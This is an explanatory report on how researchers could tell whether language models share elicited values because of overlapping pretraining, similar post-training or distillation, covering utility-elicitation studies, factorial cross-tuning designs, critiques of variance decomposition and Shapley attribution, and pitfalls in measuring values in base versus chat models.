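# How to find out whether language models share values because of pretraining, post-training or distillation

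## What value similarity between models is and where it could come from

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude are large language models with further training. A researcher can ask a model whether it would rather see global poverty fall by 10% or receive a kayak, put thousands of such questions to it in a fixed format, and turn the answers into a ranking. A model's elicited values are the preferences, stances or rankings that it shows under a fixed questioning procedure. The term does not imply that the model has values internally. Value similarity is the agreement between two models' elicited values on the same items, usually measured as a correlation or a percentage of matching answers.

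Models from competing developers often express similar values. They may have learned from much the same text in pretraining, their developers may have used similar post-training to turn them into assistants, or some may have learned from other models' output through distillation. If the shared text is responsible, a new developer who trains a model on the web will give it roughly the usual values without meaning to. If distillation is responsible, the quirks of one popular model could turn up in dozens of others.

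### The convergence finding

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues quantified the observation in *Utility Engineering* (February 2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as the gift of a kayak, a national carbon tax and an asteroid strike. They showed a model two descriptions at a time and asked which event it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as a reply. The researchers asked every question in both orders, because a model without a clear preference often picks the same letter whichever event it labels. The 500 events make 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about, so an algorithm chose the pairs that looked closest in preference and that it had sampled least.

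From the choices they estimated a utility for each outcome, a number that stands for how strongly the model favours it. Their statistical model, a Thurstonian model, treats the utility of an outcome x as a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability that the model picks x over y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two means lie one unit apart and each variance is 0.5, the model should pick the better outcome about 84% of the time. The fitting procedure looks for the means and variances that best reproduce the observed choices.

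Each model has a list of mean utilities, and two lists can be compared by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Mazeika and colleagues found that models with high scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, had utilities more similar to one another than models with low scores did. The paper's main text lists 18 open and 5 proprietary models, but the appendix lists 33 for most of the experiments, from Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. All 33 are finished assistants, and 23 of them are Llama or Qwen models, so many of the pairs share a developer.

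Mazeika and colleagues hypothesized that models have similar values because they were pretrained on overlapping data. This hypothesis cannot be tested by studying only finished assistants.

Some of the reported rise in similarity with capability may come from weaker models answering less consistently. The same study found this inconsistency, which lowers any correlation between models. Suppose two small models had identical preferences, but the utilities fitted to each correlated only 0.7 with those preferences, with independent errors. Their fitted utilities would correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If two large models also had identical preferences, but their fitted utilities correlated 0.95 with those preferences, the correlation between them would be about 0.90. A chart would then show convergence with capability even though the large models' preferences were no more alike than the small models'.

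Some of the agreement is also easy to reach, since any model that has learned what people generally want will put the asteroid near the bottom. A similar issue came up in a dispute about creative writing. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) reported average similarities of 71% to 82% between different models' responses to the same open-ended requests. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected that responses to unrelated prompts are an easy baseline to beat, and that much of the similarity comes from answering the same prompt. Some of the effect remained under their stricter comparison. For values, the agreement that needs explaining is on matters that divide people. There does seem to be some, as Mazeika and colleagues found that most models clustered closely together on 150 US policy proposals.

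### How a developer makes a chat model

The candidate explanations refer to different stages of training. The OLMo models are a good guide to these stages because their developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes what it did at each one. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes the second generation.

Pretraining comes first and takes at least 90% of the computation. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a large body of text. For OLMo 2, this was about 3.9 trillion tokens, over 95% of them from the web. Web text is full of people praising, condemning and recommending things, and predicting it well requires some grasp of who approves of what. Developers then train the model for a shorter period on more carefully chosen text, which they call mid-training. The result is a base model, which has not yet been trained to act as an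 assistant. When given a question, it may answer or it may continue the text with more questions.

Everything after that is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example responses to prompts. The SFT mix for the OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters contains 939,104 prompts. A response to a request for advice has a tone and often a stance, and the model learns these along with the format.

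Preference optimization trains a model on pairs of responses, making the better response in each pair more probable. OLMo 2 uses a common method for this, direct preference optimization (DPO). The choice of which response is better is an obvious way for values to enter the model. For OLMo 2, GPT-4o rated responses for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and how well they followed instructions. The developers used the response with the highest average rating as the better one and drew the worse one from the rest.

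Reinforcement learning is the last stage and produces the final chat model. The model generates its own answers, and training strengthens those that earn a reward. OLMo 2 was rewarded for things a program can check, such as the right answer to a mathematics problem, which leaves little room for opinion in the reward itself. Other developers have also rewarded responses that human raters would like, so the raters' tastes directly affect the reward.

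### Distillation and lineage

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs or token probabilities of another, the teacher. A teacher's output can be used at almost any stage of training, not only at the end.

In the next OLMo generation, text written by other models entered before post-training began. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini to write step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o mini to turn Reddit discussions into multiple-choice questions, and Alibaba's Qwen3 to rewrite mathematical web pages. The developers used all of this in mid-training, which is part of training the base model, along with ordinary instruction data to prepare the model for post-training. Olmo 3 Base therefore fits the definition of a base model only loosely, and a preference found in it need not have come from human writing.

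Teacher models also supply data for post-training. The preference data for OLMo 2 contain responses from 20 models of various families and sizes. Synthetic examples can introduce unwanted habits. Walsh and colleagues noticed that prompts mentioning a date cutoff were associated with responses that opened "As an AI language model...", and filtered those prompts out for later versions.

Models can also become similar without any developer choosing to train on another model's output. *The One-Word Census* (2026), a comparison of 105 models, notes that models now train on web text, a growing share of which other models wrote. A developer who only collects web pages therefore still takes in some of that output.

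A model's lineage is the chain of models and training runs it descends from, including any teachers whose outputs it learned from. A model's name is a poor guide to its lineage. Nemotron-Cascade has the name of an Nvidia model family, but the table of training ancestry in *Coopshift* (2026) lists its base as Qwen3-8B-Base, an Alibaba model. Even a documented lineage can have a gap. The SFT release of SmolLM2, another family in the table, lists a long-context version as its parent, but the researchers evaluated a different published checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training) as the base model.

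### Three candidate sources

One possible source of similar values is overlapping pretraining text. Of the 3.9 trillion tokens in OLMo 2's pretraining mix, 3.71 trillion come from DCLM-Baseline, a filtered web collection that anyone can download. A second developer who started from the same collection would share nearly all of that text, even with no connection to OLMo. The subject matter of the shared text may matter as well as the amount. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that models come to behave the way their training text describes AI behaving. If so, developers who train on the same articles about AI could get similar assistants.

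Similar post-training can make models alike even when their pretraining differs. In *Alignment Pretraining*, the researchers followed the Olmo 3 procedure for SFT and DPO, with 2.1 million SFT examples, 302,406 of them from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Models in both groups therefore learned from whatever stances those examples contain. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, fine-tuned one base model, Llama-3.1-8B, on eleven mixtures of answers typical of Democrats and of Republicans. They then tested it on survey questions where the two parties' majorities differ. Among the model's answers that matched either party's majority, the share that matched the Democratic one ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, depending on the mixture. The researchers deliberately trained the model on partisan answers to reworded versions of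 the test questions, so this range shows what post-training can do but is little evidence of what a commercial pipeline usually does.

Post-training can push different developers' models in the same direction even if the developers share no data. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) gives an example from writing style. After post-training, 16 of 17 models matched the user's spelling less than their base models had, and all 17 matched the user's register less. Spelling isn't a value, but a shared idea of how an assistant should sound could plausibly make models' opinions more alike too.

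Liu and colleagues also tested distillation. Their teachers were versions of Llama-3.1-8B that had acquired a group's opinions, and their students were small models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. The students picked up the teachers' preferences even though the training material contained no explicit opinion questions.

### Why two finished models cannot settle it

GPT-4o and OLMo 2 13B Instruct are both in Mazeika and colleagues' list. Suppose that they rank the 500 outcomes in nearly the same order. Pretraining could explain the agreement, because both models were trained on web text. Post-training could also explain it, because both developers wanted a helpful, honest assistant and trained for it. A third possible explanation is a process that resembles distillation, since GPT-4o rated the responses from which OLMo 2 learned its preferences. Each explanation predicts the agreement,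 and all three could be partly true. Asking the models more questions would measure the agreement more precisely, but it would not show how much each explanation contributes.

Disagreement between finished models would be no more informative than agreement. Two base models might share a preference that one developer's post-training then removed, and comparing only the finished models would not reveal that the base models had shared it.

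Comparing more models helps less than it seems to, because the possible causes of similarity change together. Newer models tend to be more capable, and they have also had more opportunity to learn from other models' text. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compared 18 model configurations from 11 vendors on a task that doesn't involve values, picking out sentences in web documents. Agreement rose with model size and most of all with release date. Two models from 2024 agreed at +0.056 and two from 2026 at +0.178, compared with +0.040 among human readers. Such a trend is consistent with every explanation for the similarity.

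### Which models permit experiments

Researchers can separate the possible causes of value similarity by changing one factor and keeping the others fixed, but what they can change depends on what the developer has released. With open weights, anyone can download a model and train it further. Liu and colleagues did this to give one base model eleven different sets of opinions. But the weights, which Walsh and colleagues call only the final artifacts of a long process, don't reveal what the model was trained on before. Sometimes developers don't release the base model either, as when Alibaba released Qwen 3 32B. Fully open projects such as OLMo, Marin and Apertus also publish the training data, and the OLMo releases include the training code and the checkpoints saved during training. Researchers can then look for the point in training at which a preference appears, or repeat a stage with different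 data.

Repeating pretraining costs much more than repeating post-training. Ettinger and colleagues report that training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think took about 56 days on 1,024 processors, or $2.75 million at market rates. Pretraining, including mid-training and a stage for long documents, took about 47 of those days. Post-training took about nine, including repeated runs to find good settings. An experimenter with a modest budget can afford many rounds of post-training on a model somebody else has pretrained, but can rarely afford to repeat pretraining at full size.

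Outsiders can send questions to a closed frontier model and compare the replies, but they cannot see its training text, query its base model or find out which models it was distilled from. Jiang and colleagues suggested that the similar responses in their data might come from shared data pipelines or contamination from synthetic text, but left the cause open because the training details were proprietary.

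## Stating the question so that an experiment can answer it

To test the claim that two models agree because of their pretraining, an experimenter has to specify what to measure. The counterfactual question is how much less similar their values would be if they had not shared pretraining and everything else about them had stayed the same. That difference is the effect of sharing pretraining. The effects of sharing post-training and of learning from the same teacher can be defined in the same way.

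Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, applied this kind of definition to the training stages of a single model. Y(1) is the model's behaviour after all its training, and Y(0) is the behaviour it would have shown without the updates from one stage. The effect of the stage is Y(1) − Y(0). The finished model shows only Y(1), so they estimated Y(0) from a record of the training run and checked the estimates by retraining without the stage. For a language model that classified toxic comments, the estimated and retrained effects correlated at 0.86 to 0.98, depending on the stage. For an image model that classified faces, the lowest correlation was 0.55. Their bound on the error grows exponentially with the amount of training remaining when the stage begins, so the effect of pretraining may be hard to estimate without redoing it.

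Value similarity needs a slightly different counterfactual, because it is a property of a pair of models and because leaving out pretraining makes little sense. A network without pretraining would produce gibberish and have no elicited values to compare. The experimenter has to replace one model's pretraining with something else, and the question has to specify the replacement. Similarity might change very little if one filtered web collection is swapped for another, but a lot if the new collection contains no discussion of AI. Both experiments measure "the effect of not sharing pretraining data", and their results could differ and both be correct.

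### Two base models and two post-training sets

Take two base models, A and B, with different pretraining, and two post-training sets, X and Y. Training each base on each set gives four chat models: AX, AY, BX and BY. Suppose an experimenter trains each of them more than once with different seeds, compares all the pairs, and gets these average similarities (the numbers are invented):

| | Different post-training | Same post-training |
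|---|---|---|
| **Different base** | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| **Same base** | 0.65 | 0.90 |

AX and BY share neither factor, so they belong in the cell with 0.50. AX and AY share a base, and AX and BX share a post-training set. The 0.90 is the similarity between two runs of the same recipe that differ only in seed. It is the noise ceiling, the highest similarity one can expect to observe.

Sharing only a base raises similarity from 0.50 to 0.65, and sharing only post-training raises it from 0.50 to 0.80. If the effects were additive, a pair that shared both would reach 0.50 + 0.15 + 0.30 = 0.95, but the table has 0.90. A shared base adds 0.15 when the models have different post-training and 0.10 when they have the same post-training. Shared post-training adds 0.30 when the bases differ and 0.25 when they are the same. The answer to "how much would similarity fall?" therefore depends on which pair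 of models the question is about.

Similarity can be treated as the percentage of 100 questions that two models answer the same way. Every pair might agree on 50 of them. Two models agree on another 10 only if they share a base, on 25 only if they share post-training, and on 5 if they share either one or both. The last 10 vary with the seed and, for simplicity, never match. These counts reproduce all four cells. The sum of the two gains is too high because it counts the 5 questions twice.

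Other counts would fit the four averages too. There could be 10 questions on which sharing either factor is enough for the models to agree, and 5 on which they agree only if they share both. The averages give only the net interaction, which here is −0.05.

The interaction also depends on the scale. If the similarities are correlations, a statistician might first apply Fisher's z-transformation, which stretches the scale near 1. Adding the gains on that scale and converting back gives a prediction of about 0.87, so the observed 0.90 is now higher than predicted. An experimenter who reports that pretraining and post-training "reinforce" or "overlap" each other should name the scale.

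### The similarity that every pair shares

AX and BY have different bases and different post-training sets, but their similarity is 0.50. This is larger than either gain, and the experiment doesn't show where it comes from. Overlapping web text, similar post-training data, a common teacher and questions that are easy to agree on could all contribute.

A cause that is common to every model in the sample produces no variation between them, so neither clustering nor variance decomposition can detect it, however many seeds or questions the experimenter adds. Clustering groups models by their differences. In this example it would probably put AX with BX and AY with BY, because post-training makes the larger difference. Variance decomposition divides the variation around the average model among the base, the post-training, their interaction and the seed. An influence that moves every model by the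 same amount also moves the average, so subtracting the average removes it. Raw similarity still shows the 0.50 that needs explaining.

Looking only at the differences can reverse the conclusion. An analyst who did so would report that post-training matters about twice as much as pretraining, 0.30 against 0.15. But if the entire 0.50 comes from web text that A and B share, pretraining would account for at least 0.60 of the 0.90 similarity between two runs of AX, and post-training for at most 0.30.

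Epidemiologists have the same problem. *Sick individuals and sick populations* (Rose, 1985) points out that if everyone in a population is equally exposed to a necessary cause of a disease, studies that compare individuals within that population will miss the cause and find only markers of susceptibility. *Economic and social determinants of disease* (Marmot, 2001) gives the example of a population in which everyone has smoked the same amount. Smoking could not explain why one person in that population got lung cancer and another did not.

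Even when exposure varies, the share of variance a cause explains can be a poor guide to its importance. Marmot describes a study of British civil servants in which age, smoking and employment level together explained only 7% of the individual variance in lung cancer mortality, although smokers accounted for 95% of the lung cancer deaths.

Researchers can identify a common cause by removing or changing it for just one of the two models. Suppose they pretrain a third base model, C, exactly like A except that its data lack the suspected text, and then train it on X. If the similarity is 0.50 between AX and BY but 0.20 between CX and BY, the text accounts for 0.30 of the 0.50.

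If the similarity stays at 0.50, the result is harder to interpret, because the text may have no effect or X may instil the same preferences on its own. If the text and X are each sufficient to instil them, removing only one changes nothing, so the experimenter has to remove both to see an effect.

Someone who can't afford to pretrain C can look for an existing model that never had the suspected cause. Marmot suggests doing the equivalent for smoking by comparing the population with another in which few people smoke. He adds that researchers traditionally distrust such comparisons because the people who get lung cancer may not be the ones who smoke. For language models, the main worry is that a model from a separate lineage will also differ in many other ways.

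### Lewontin's argument

The best-known version of this objection to variance analysis comes from genetics. Richard Lewontin's 1974 paper *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* attacked attempts to divide human traits such as IQ between genes and environment. If two men each lay bricks, he wrote, you can measure their contributions by counting bricks. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it is absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. Genes and environment interact in the second way, so it is meaningless to say how many inches of someone's height are due to genes.

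Geneticists had responded by asking about deviations from the average instead. In the usual linear model

Y − μ = (G − μ) + (E − μ) + GE + e

Y is an individual's trait, μ is the population average, G is the average for everyone with the same genotype, and E is the average for everyone in the same environment. GE is the interaction and e is what is left over. Lewontin objected that this replaces the original question with a different one. Every term is in units of the trait, so a small environmental term could mean either that the environment has little influence or that the environments in the sample hardly differed. The averages also depend on which genotypes and environments were common. He called the analysis "local" because it describes one population at one time.

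In one of Lewontin's examples, two genotypes have traits that both increase with temperature, along lines that cross. Averaged over the full range of temperatures, neither genotype has the higher value. In a population that lives mostly in the cold, one genotype nearly always has the higher value, and the analysis shows a strong genetic effect with very little interaction. Lewontin also showed that fixing one factor can increase the total variance, if the other factor matters more than usual at that fixed value. Even if a trait has a heritability of 1.0, meaning that genetic differences account for all the variation, a simple change in the environment could still transform it.

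He thought researchers should study the norm of reaction, a table of the trait's value for every combination of genotype and environment. The variance analysis describes the causes correctly only when genetic and environmental effects are additive, meaning that the gap between two genotypes is the same in every environment.

The same argument applies if we treat the base model as the genotype and post-training as the environment. Liu and colleagues trained one base model on eleven mixtures of partisan opinions, which gives something close to a norm of reaction. On survey questions that the training data did not cover, the models' preferences changed with the mixture mainly when one group's share was between 30% and 70%, and then levelled off. A researcher who compared mixtures of 30%, 50% and 70% would therefore find that post-training data had a clear effect on these questions, while one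 who compared 80%, 90% and 100% would find little effect.

Language models are much easier to study than people in two respects. Lewontin wrote that norms of reaction for complex human traits are impossible to measure, because nobody can test the same genotype in a variety of environments. But a base model is a file, so a researcher can put identical copies of it through as many kinds of post-training as the budget allows. Lewontin also warned that genotypes may not be spread evenly across environments. Released models have this problem in an extreme form, since developers normally apply their own post-training to their own base models, but an experimenter can pair any base model with any post-training dataset. Controlled experiments on models are therefore much closer to what Lewontin wanted than the heritability studies he criticized.

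His point about locality still applies in full. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, for instance, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) crossed two base models with two instruction datasets to trace cognitive biases. Three seeds per combination gave them twelve models, and so 66 pairs, but still only two base models.

Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, complained that Lewontin's own examples blur the difference between effects and measurable factors, and so hide how hard it is to get from seeing that plant varieties differ to finding the genetic factor responsible. "Base model" is a label, like the name of a plant variety. A and B differ in their text, filtering, architecture, tokenizer and size, and a gain of 0.15 from sharing a base could be due to any of these. Attributing the gain to the text requires a matched control,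 a model that differs from A only in its text.

### Why shares of the credit are unreliable

The percentage of the similarity that is due to pretraining, a figure people often want, depends on how widely the experimenter varied each factor. Suppose the experimenter in the invented example had replaced Y with X′, a lightly reworded copy of X. AX and AX′ might then have a similarity of 0.88, and AX and BX′ a similarity of 0.78. The cells with the same post-training would stay at 0.80 and 0.90. Sharing a base would now add 0.10 and sharing post-training only 0.02, so the base would look five times as important, even though A, B and X had not changed.

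The similarity between pairs that share neither factor has meanwhile risen from 0.50 to 0.78. Most of the influence of post-training is now part of the similarity common to all pairs, so the analysis can't detect it. The easiest studies to run have this weakness, because the popular open post-training datasets resemble one another more than two arbitrary datasets would.

Even with fixed numbers, the shares depend on the order in which the base and post-training are matched. Matching the base first credits 0.15 of the rise from 0.50 to 0.90 to the base and 0.25 to post-training. Matching post-training first credits 0.10 to the base and 0.30 to post-training. The base's share of the rise is 37.5% in the first case and 25% in the second. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) discusses the same problem for economic forecasts, where changing the inputs one at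 a time allocates their interaction according to the order the analyst chose.

The standard remedy is the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, which averages each factor's contribution over every possible order of changing the factors. Here the base gets (0.15 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.125 and post-training gets (0.30 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.275. *Why did the distribution change?* (2021) explains that the shares always add up to the total, factors that contribute equally get equal shares, and a factor that never makes a difference gets nothing. But the method requires a result for every combination of factors, which means eight results for pretraining, post-training and a teacher.

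Averaging over orders also has a conceptual drawback, because it includes orders in which the training never happened. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Data Value*, imagine a model that trains twice on identical data. The first round improves it by 5 units and the second by 1, since little remains to be learned. The Shapley value also depends on how much the second round would have improved the untrained model. If that is 5 units, each round gets credit for 3. Zheng and colleagues prefer to judge each contribution in the context in which it occurred, which gives 5 and 1.

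The better method depends on the question. A developer who has a base model and is choosing post-training data needs to know the effect of that data on that base. Someone comparing the general influence of two factors with no natural order may want the average. For value similarity, either summary loses information in the four original numbers. If a study publishes all four, readers can calculate whichever share they need.

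Shapley values average over the order in which factors are counted, not the order in which a model is trained. Liu and colleagues found that the order of training matters too. After SFT, models trained with DPO and then GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, exaggerated the imbalance of opinions in their training data less than models trained with GRPO and then DPO. They compared five training paths because each stage starts from the model the previous stage produced, so a single sequence can't separate a stage's own effect from what the model inherited.

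### Revealing a disposition and creating one

Suppose a base model gives erratic answers about a carbon tax, and the chat model made from it consistently favours one. Post-training made the answers consistent, but the preference itself may not have come from the post-training data. The base model may already have leaned that way, and post-training may only have taught it to answer questions.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, draw this distinction for capabilities. Post-training elicits a behaviour if the base model could already produce it in a realistic number of attempts and post-training makes it more frequent. Post-training creates a behaviour if the base model could not produce it in a realistic number of attempts but the post-trained model can.

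They also show how a behaviour can seem to come from nowhere. In reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the base model, the ideal result for two possible answers a and b is

log [q(a) / q(b)] = log [p₀(a) / p₀(b)] + [R(a) − R(b)] / β

where p₀ is the probability of an answer before training, q is its probability afterwards, R is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose that a and b are the only answers, a earns 1 more unit of reward than b, and β is 0.2, so training adds 5 to the log-odds of a. If base model A gives answer a 2% of the time, its chat model will give it about 75% of the time. If base model B gives it 0.2% of the time, its chat model will reach only about 23%. Both bases nearly always answered b, and they received identical training, yet the two chat models now prefer different answers. The disagreement came from a difference between the bases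 that a comparison of their most likely answers would have missed.

Li and Liu's test samples the base model many times. With 100 samples, answer a has an 87% chance of appearing at least once from A and an 18% chance from B. For values, this test is too easy to pass. A model that has read the web can produce almost any opinion on a carbon tax if sampled enough times, so nearly every change in its values would count as elicitation. The question should therefore be whether the base model already tended towards one opinion, rather than whether it could merely express it.

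*Value Drifts* (2025), which traces models' values through post-training, defines values as latent positions and stances as the explicit positions that reveal them. What this report calls elicited values are closer to stances. If no prompt can bring out a latent position in the base model, the model's answers alone cannot show whether it had that position.

We can learn more by varying the post-training data. A and B would each be trained on several neutral sets, which teach the model to answer questions but have nothing to do with taxes or the climate, and on other sets that argue for the tax. If the models made from A favour the tax after every neutral set, and the models made from B never do, the base supplied the preference and post-training revealed it. If both bases acquire the preference, and only from the sets that argue for the tax, the post-training data supplied it. Mixed results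 are likely, since a preference can start as a weak tendency in the base and grow stronger with training. The neutral sets also need to be chosen carefully, because Liu and colleagues' distillation experiment showed that data written by an opinionated model may not be neutral even when its subject is.

### What each design can show

The designs below differ in which of these counterfactuals they can test.

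| Design | What it varies | What it holds fixed | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing finished models | Nothing by design; the models differ in many ways at once | The questions | How similar the models are | Which shared factor made them similar |
| Following one model through training | The checkpoint | The training run and the questions | When a preference appears or changes | Whether that stage created the preference or revealed it |
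| Cross-tuning | The base model and the post-training set | The training method and the questions | How much sharing either factor raises similarity, for those bases and sets | The source of similarity common to every pair |
| Changing the post-training of one base | The data, the method or the order of stages | The base model | How far post-training can move that model's values | How much of the similarity between released models is due to post-training |
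| Changing the pretraining data | One part of the text | The architecture, the other text and the post-training | The effect of that text, even if all existing models learned from it | The effect of the text left in place |
| Distillation with a matched control | The teacher's values | The student, the prompts and the training method | Whether values pass from teacher to student | How often this has happened among released models |
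| Looking for undisclosed distillation | Nothing by design; the researcher inspects existing releases | The test prompts | Whether a model has traces of another model's output | Whether its values came from that output |
| Comparing separate lineages | Data, developer and teachers, all together | The questions | Whether similarity persists without a suspected common source | Which of the differences explains a drop in similarity |

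## Measuring values comparably in base and chat models

Several of these designs require measuring values in both base and chat models, but the two kinds of model may not mean the same thing by their answers to the same question. When asked whether the country should adopt a carbon tax, a chat model replies as an assistant. A base model may not answer at all, and any answer it gives is a prediction of how some writer would continue the text.

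Suppose a researcher samples 100 answers from each model, and 60 from each favour a carbon tax. The base model's 60% may reflect the mix of people who write about carbon taxes online, while the chat model's may reflect the assistant's slight preference for the tax. The equal percentages are therefore only weak evidence that post-training left the model's view of carbon taxes unchanged.

### Four ways of asking

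Mazeika and colleagues used forced choice. A prompt in that style might read:

> Which of these would you rather see happen? Option A: your country introduces a carbon tax. Option B: your country cuts income tax by 1%. Reply with A or B and nothing else.

Mazeika and colleagues sampled ten replies with the two options in each order and used the share of the 20 that favoured each outcome. Forced choice gives numbers that are easy to compare, but it hides indifference. When the options were $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o picked "A" whichever came first. When $10,000 or $1,000 replaced the $3,000, its choice depended on the content of the options. The researchers read the constant "A" as indifference, and averaging over both orders made their fitted utilities better at predicting new choices. A base model may instead pick "A" every time because that letter is the most likely next token after text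 in that format.

Researchers who can see a model's token probabilities don't need a reply at all. They can give it an unfinished sentence:

> In my opinion, a national carbon tax is

They then compare the probabilities of approving words (good, fair, necessary) and disapproving words (bad, unfair, harmful) as the next word:

s = log Σ p(approving words) − log Σ p(disapproving words)

A positive s means the model leans towards approval. The method suits base models because they only have to continue a sentence. However, "good" is a more common word than "harmful" whatever the subject, so the researcher should subtract the score for a neutral sentence such as "In my opinion, it is". A chat model may also give the listed words very little probability. If it nearly always continues with "a complex issue", the six words might share 0.1% of the probability, and s would describe a reply the model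 almost never gives.

Differences between tokenizers also cause problems for word lists. One model may treat "unfair" as a single token while another splits it into "un" and "fair". If the researcher reads only the first token, the second model will appear to disapprove of the tax even when "un" would have continued as "unavoidable". Adding the log-probabilities of the parts, log p(un) + log p(fair | un), fixes this by scoring the whole word. A space at the end of the prompt can also change the result, because many tokenizers attach the space to the word that follows.

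A third method lets the model write freely and has another model classify the text. *Value Drifts* used 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. A question in this style would be:

> Should the government make petrol more expensive to slow climate change?

The researchers sampled five replies to each question, of up to 256 tokens, and asked GPT-4o whether each reply supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. They then averaged GPT-4o's probabilities for the three labels over the replies. This is closer than a multiple-choice test to the way people use assistants, but it works less well on base models, because their replies can go off topic and GPT-4o will probably label a reply with no stance as neutral.

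The fourth method is to write a prompt that makes a base model more likely to answer. In *Value Drifts*, the researchers added one word for the base models:

> Should the government make petrol more expensive to slow climate change? Response:

The cue makes an answer more likely, but it leaves open who is responding, a minister, a columnist or a chatbot. A few-shot prompt does more by putting several solved examples before the real question:

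> Which is heavier? 1. a horse 2. a mouse. Answer: 1. Which is colder? 1. steam 2. ice. Answer: 2. Should the country adopt a carbon tax? 1. yes 2. no. Answer:

The examples in the prompt can bias the result. If three out of four end in "1", the model is more likely to continue with "1". If they contain opinions, they suggest what sort of person is filling in the form. Factual examples with balanced answers reduce both problems.

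If a researcher gives the base model a few-shot prompt and the chat model its usual chat format, the comparison changes the prompt as well as the model. An easy check is to give the chat model the few-shot prompt too. If its answers differ between the two formats as much as the base and chat models' answers did, the format alone could explain the apparent effect of post-training.

### Why Liu and colleagues did not score their base models

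Liu and colleagues started from three base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B. For each survey question, they recorded the option number that the model scored highest as the next token. Before any post-training, all three models picked option 1 on at least 94.9% of the questions in every question set. The researchers decided that these answers could not count as value preferences, because nobody had yet trained the models to reply with an option number, and left the base models out of their analysis of values.

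Scoring them would have given Llama and OLMo a false value similarity of 100%, because both chose option 1 on all 200 questions that divide Democrats and Republicans. Any later disagreement between the chat models would then have seemed to be caused by post-training.

A base model's preference may still be recoverable from its probabilities. Suppose it gives option 1 a probability of 97% when "support" comes first and 93% when "oppose" comes first. It picks option 1 both times, but slightly more confidently when that option is "support". Averaging over the two orders gives "support" a probability of 52%. If position and content each add a fixed amount to the log-odds, removing the position effect on that scale gives about 61%. Such a faint signal should count as a preference only if it reappears when the researcher rewords the question.

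### Refusals and the judge's leanings

Chat models refuse to take sides more often than base models do, and a scoring scheme with only "support", "neutral" and "oppose" has no obvious place for a refusal except "neutral". Suppose two base models answer 100 questions and agree on 50. Their chat versions both refuse the same 40 questions and agree on 30 of the 60 they answer. If refusals count as neutral, measured similarity rises from 50% to 70%, even though the models still agree on half of the questions they answer.

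*Value Drifts* has a likely example of this. Models fine-tuned on WildChat gave more neutral answers, which the researchers attribute to GPT-3.5's refusal-style replies in that dataset. A shared habit of refusing is a real similarity that developers may care about, but it is different from agreeing on an issue such as immigration. Researchers can report separately how often two models refuse the same questions and how often they agree when both answer. The second figure is also biased, since the questions both models answer are probably the less contentious ones.

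The judge can also make models look more alike than they are. Two of the *Value Drifts* researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's classifications by hand and agreed with 92%. That is reassuring about the average, though with a sample this small the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 96%. The direction of the errors matters more than their number. Random errors make any two models look less alike, but a judge that tends to read vague text about climate policy as support pushes every model's score in the same direction on the same questions, which makes them look more alike. The usual check on a judge should therefore cover base and chat outputs separately, and a second judge from another developer would help to expose a shared bias. GPT-4o would be an awkward choice for judging OLMo 2, because it also rated the responses from which that model learned its preferences.

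### Does the format create the values?

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argued in *Randomness, Not Representation* that survey results of this kind can depend heavily on format. They tested five chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had answered. In one experiment they reversed the order of the options, and in another they had the models reply with the text of an option instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the models' answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human answers.

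They also had the models judge 600 pairs of cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking for an explanation before the rating had its largest effect, 0.77, on long-term versus short-term orientation. Switching from a direct comparison of two letters to separate ratings had less effect, at most 0.168.

A yardstick based on countries isn't quite right for comparing models. A shift that is equal on every question doesn't change the correlation between two models' scores, but position effects usually do. If both models favour the first option, and the liberal answer comes first on half of the questions, their scores will be positively correlated across the questionnaire even if the models have no opinions.

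*Randomness, Not Representation* is best known for retesting a claim by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values lives in some countries far above lives in others. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o about every pair of the 11 countries used in the original study. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, it favoured some countries over others, much as in that study. On a five-point scale, it chose "No preference" for every pair. They concluded that the answers largely result from how the question is asked.

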